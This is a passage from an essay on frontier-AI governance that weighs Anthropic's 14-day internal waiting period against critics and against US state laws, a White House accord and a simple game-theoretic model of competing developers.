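The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks these measures are hopelessly inadequate. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models separate us from AI that nobody can control. Six waits of 14 days would then delay its arrival by 84 days.

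Even that may be too generous, as Häggström recognises, because it assumes no progress during the wait. Anthropic's researchers can keep using their older models. If they work at 80% of the pace the new model would allow, each wait sets them back by only a fifth of its length.

| Waiting period | Total delay over six generations if research stops | Total delay if research continues at 80% of the pace |
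|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 17 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 108 days |

Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a small first step, and says the company may lengthen the wait. He wants governments to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days on every developer. Anthropic is therefore willing to wait, on its own, about a sixth to a quarter as long as its chief executive thinks every developer should. The wait also gives staff some time to study a new model before using it to help build the next one.

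Häggström thinks that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. But if Anthropic stopped and a rival was three months behind, the delay would last about three months unless stopping also persuaded other companies or governments to act. Supporters of stopping believe it would persuade them, while Karnofsky believes that today it would not. They disagree mainly about how other people would react, which a company can't settle by studying its own models.

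### What state laws require

Amodei and Häggström would both prefer rules that applied to everyone. Three American states have passed laws on safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework describing its thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

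A developer can still change its framework. It must review the framework every year and publish a new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any important change. No official has to approve the change. Anthropic's policy sets stricter rules for revisions. Its board must approve each one after consulting the trustees, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

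New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take broadly the same approach, in which companies write and publish their own frameworks. Both take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Auditors can check whether a company is following its framework, which partly answers the complaint that companies judge their own compliance.

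A law that holds companies to their own words gives them a reason to choose those words carefully. Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The company explains that laws define catastrophic risk by specific numbers, while its own policy uses the term in its ordinary sense. In a list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a critic describes the legal document as the weaker of the two, with nothing binding on models the company uses internally. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that a developer will write one document for the law and another for its actual policy. Policymakers who peg a currency similarly hold back from strong commitments because breaking them does more damage.

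### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

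The Accord covers the main American rivals at once, which Anthropic's policy could never do. The companies signed it voluntarily, however, so a developer that breaks it faces embarrassment and the government's displeasure but no fine under the Accord itself. That displeasure can still matter. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had spent two months restricting advanced models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. Officials who act this way can respond quickly to new facts, but companies can't plan for what they will do.

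### Would laws solve the problem of rivals?

Suppose two companies are deciding whether to wait 90 days before using a new model in research. If both wait, each gains 3 because the risk falls. If neither waits, each gets 0. If only one waits, it loses 4 and its rival gains 5. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each company does better by not waiting, whatever its rival does, so neither waits and both get 0 instead of 3.

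A fine can change this. If a company expects its rival to obey, a fine above 2 is enough to make it wait, because 5 minus the fine is less than 3. If it expects the rival to break the law, the fine must be above 4. A fine between 2 and 4 therefore works only when companies expect each other to obey, just as a moderate penalty kept the central bank to its rule only when the public expected the bank to follow it.

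The state laws do not yet impose a rule of this kind. They require every large developer to have a framework and follow it, but they don't set a common level of safety, so a company can still gain an advantage by promising less. The fines are also small. A $1 million penalty is less than a millionth of Anthropic's market value of about $1.3 trillion, so publicity and lawsuits may deter a company more.

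Besides a compulsory waiting period, Amodei wants federal law to require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside each company, and to govern the overall pace of development. He argues that the law should set a minimum and leave states free to demand more. These proposals answer part of Williams and Freund's complaint that a company that blames competition for its weaker commitments should campaign harder for regulation. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* also lists an earlier draft bill from the company that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Because an American law would not bind developers in China, Amodei also wants the United States to negotiate with China and keep its limits on chip exports.

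### Can a law drop an outdated measure?

Under current state laws, a developer can drop a safeguard that has stopped being useful by changing its framework and publishing its reasons. Requirements that legislators wrote into the laws themselves are harder to change. For example, California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations roughly identifies the most capable models. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, the threshold won't cover those models until the legislature changes it.

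A compulsory waiting period could become outdated in the same way. Amodei suggests letting a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. If better tests allowed developers to check a new model in a week, the agency would also need the power to shorten the wait. That power would give companies a reason to lobby the agency long before the tests were good enough. Anthropic plans to publish its own policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is also considering another change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, to keep humans in control of how it develops new models.
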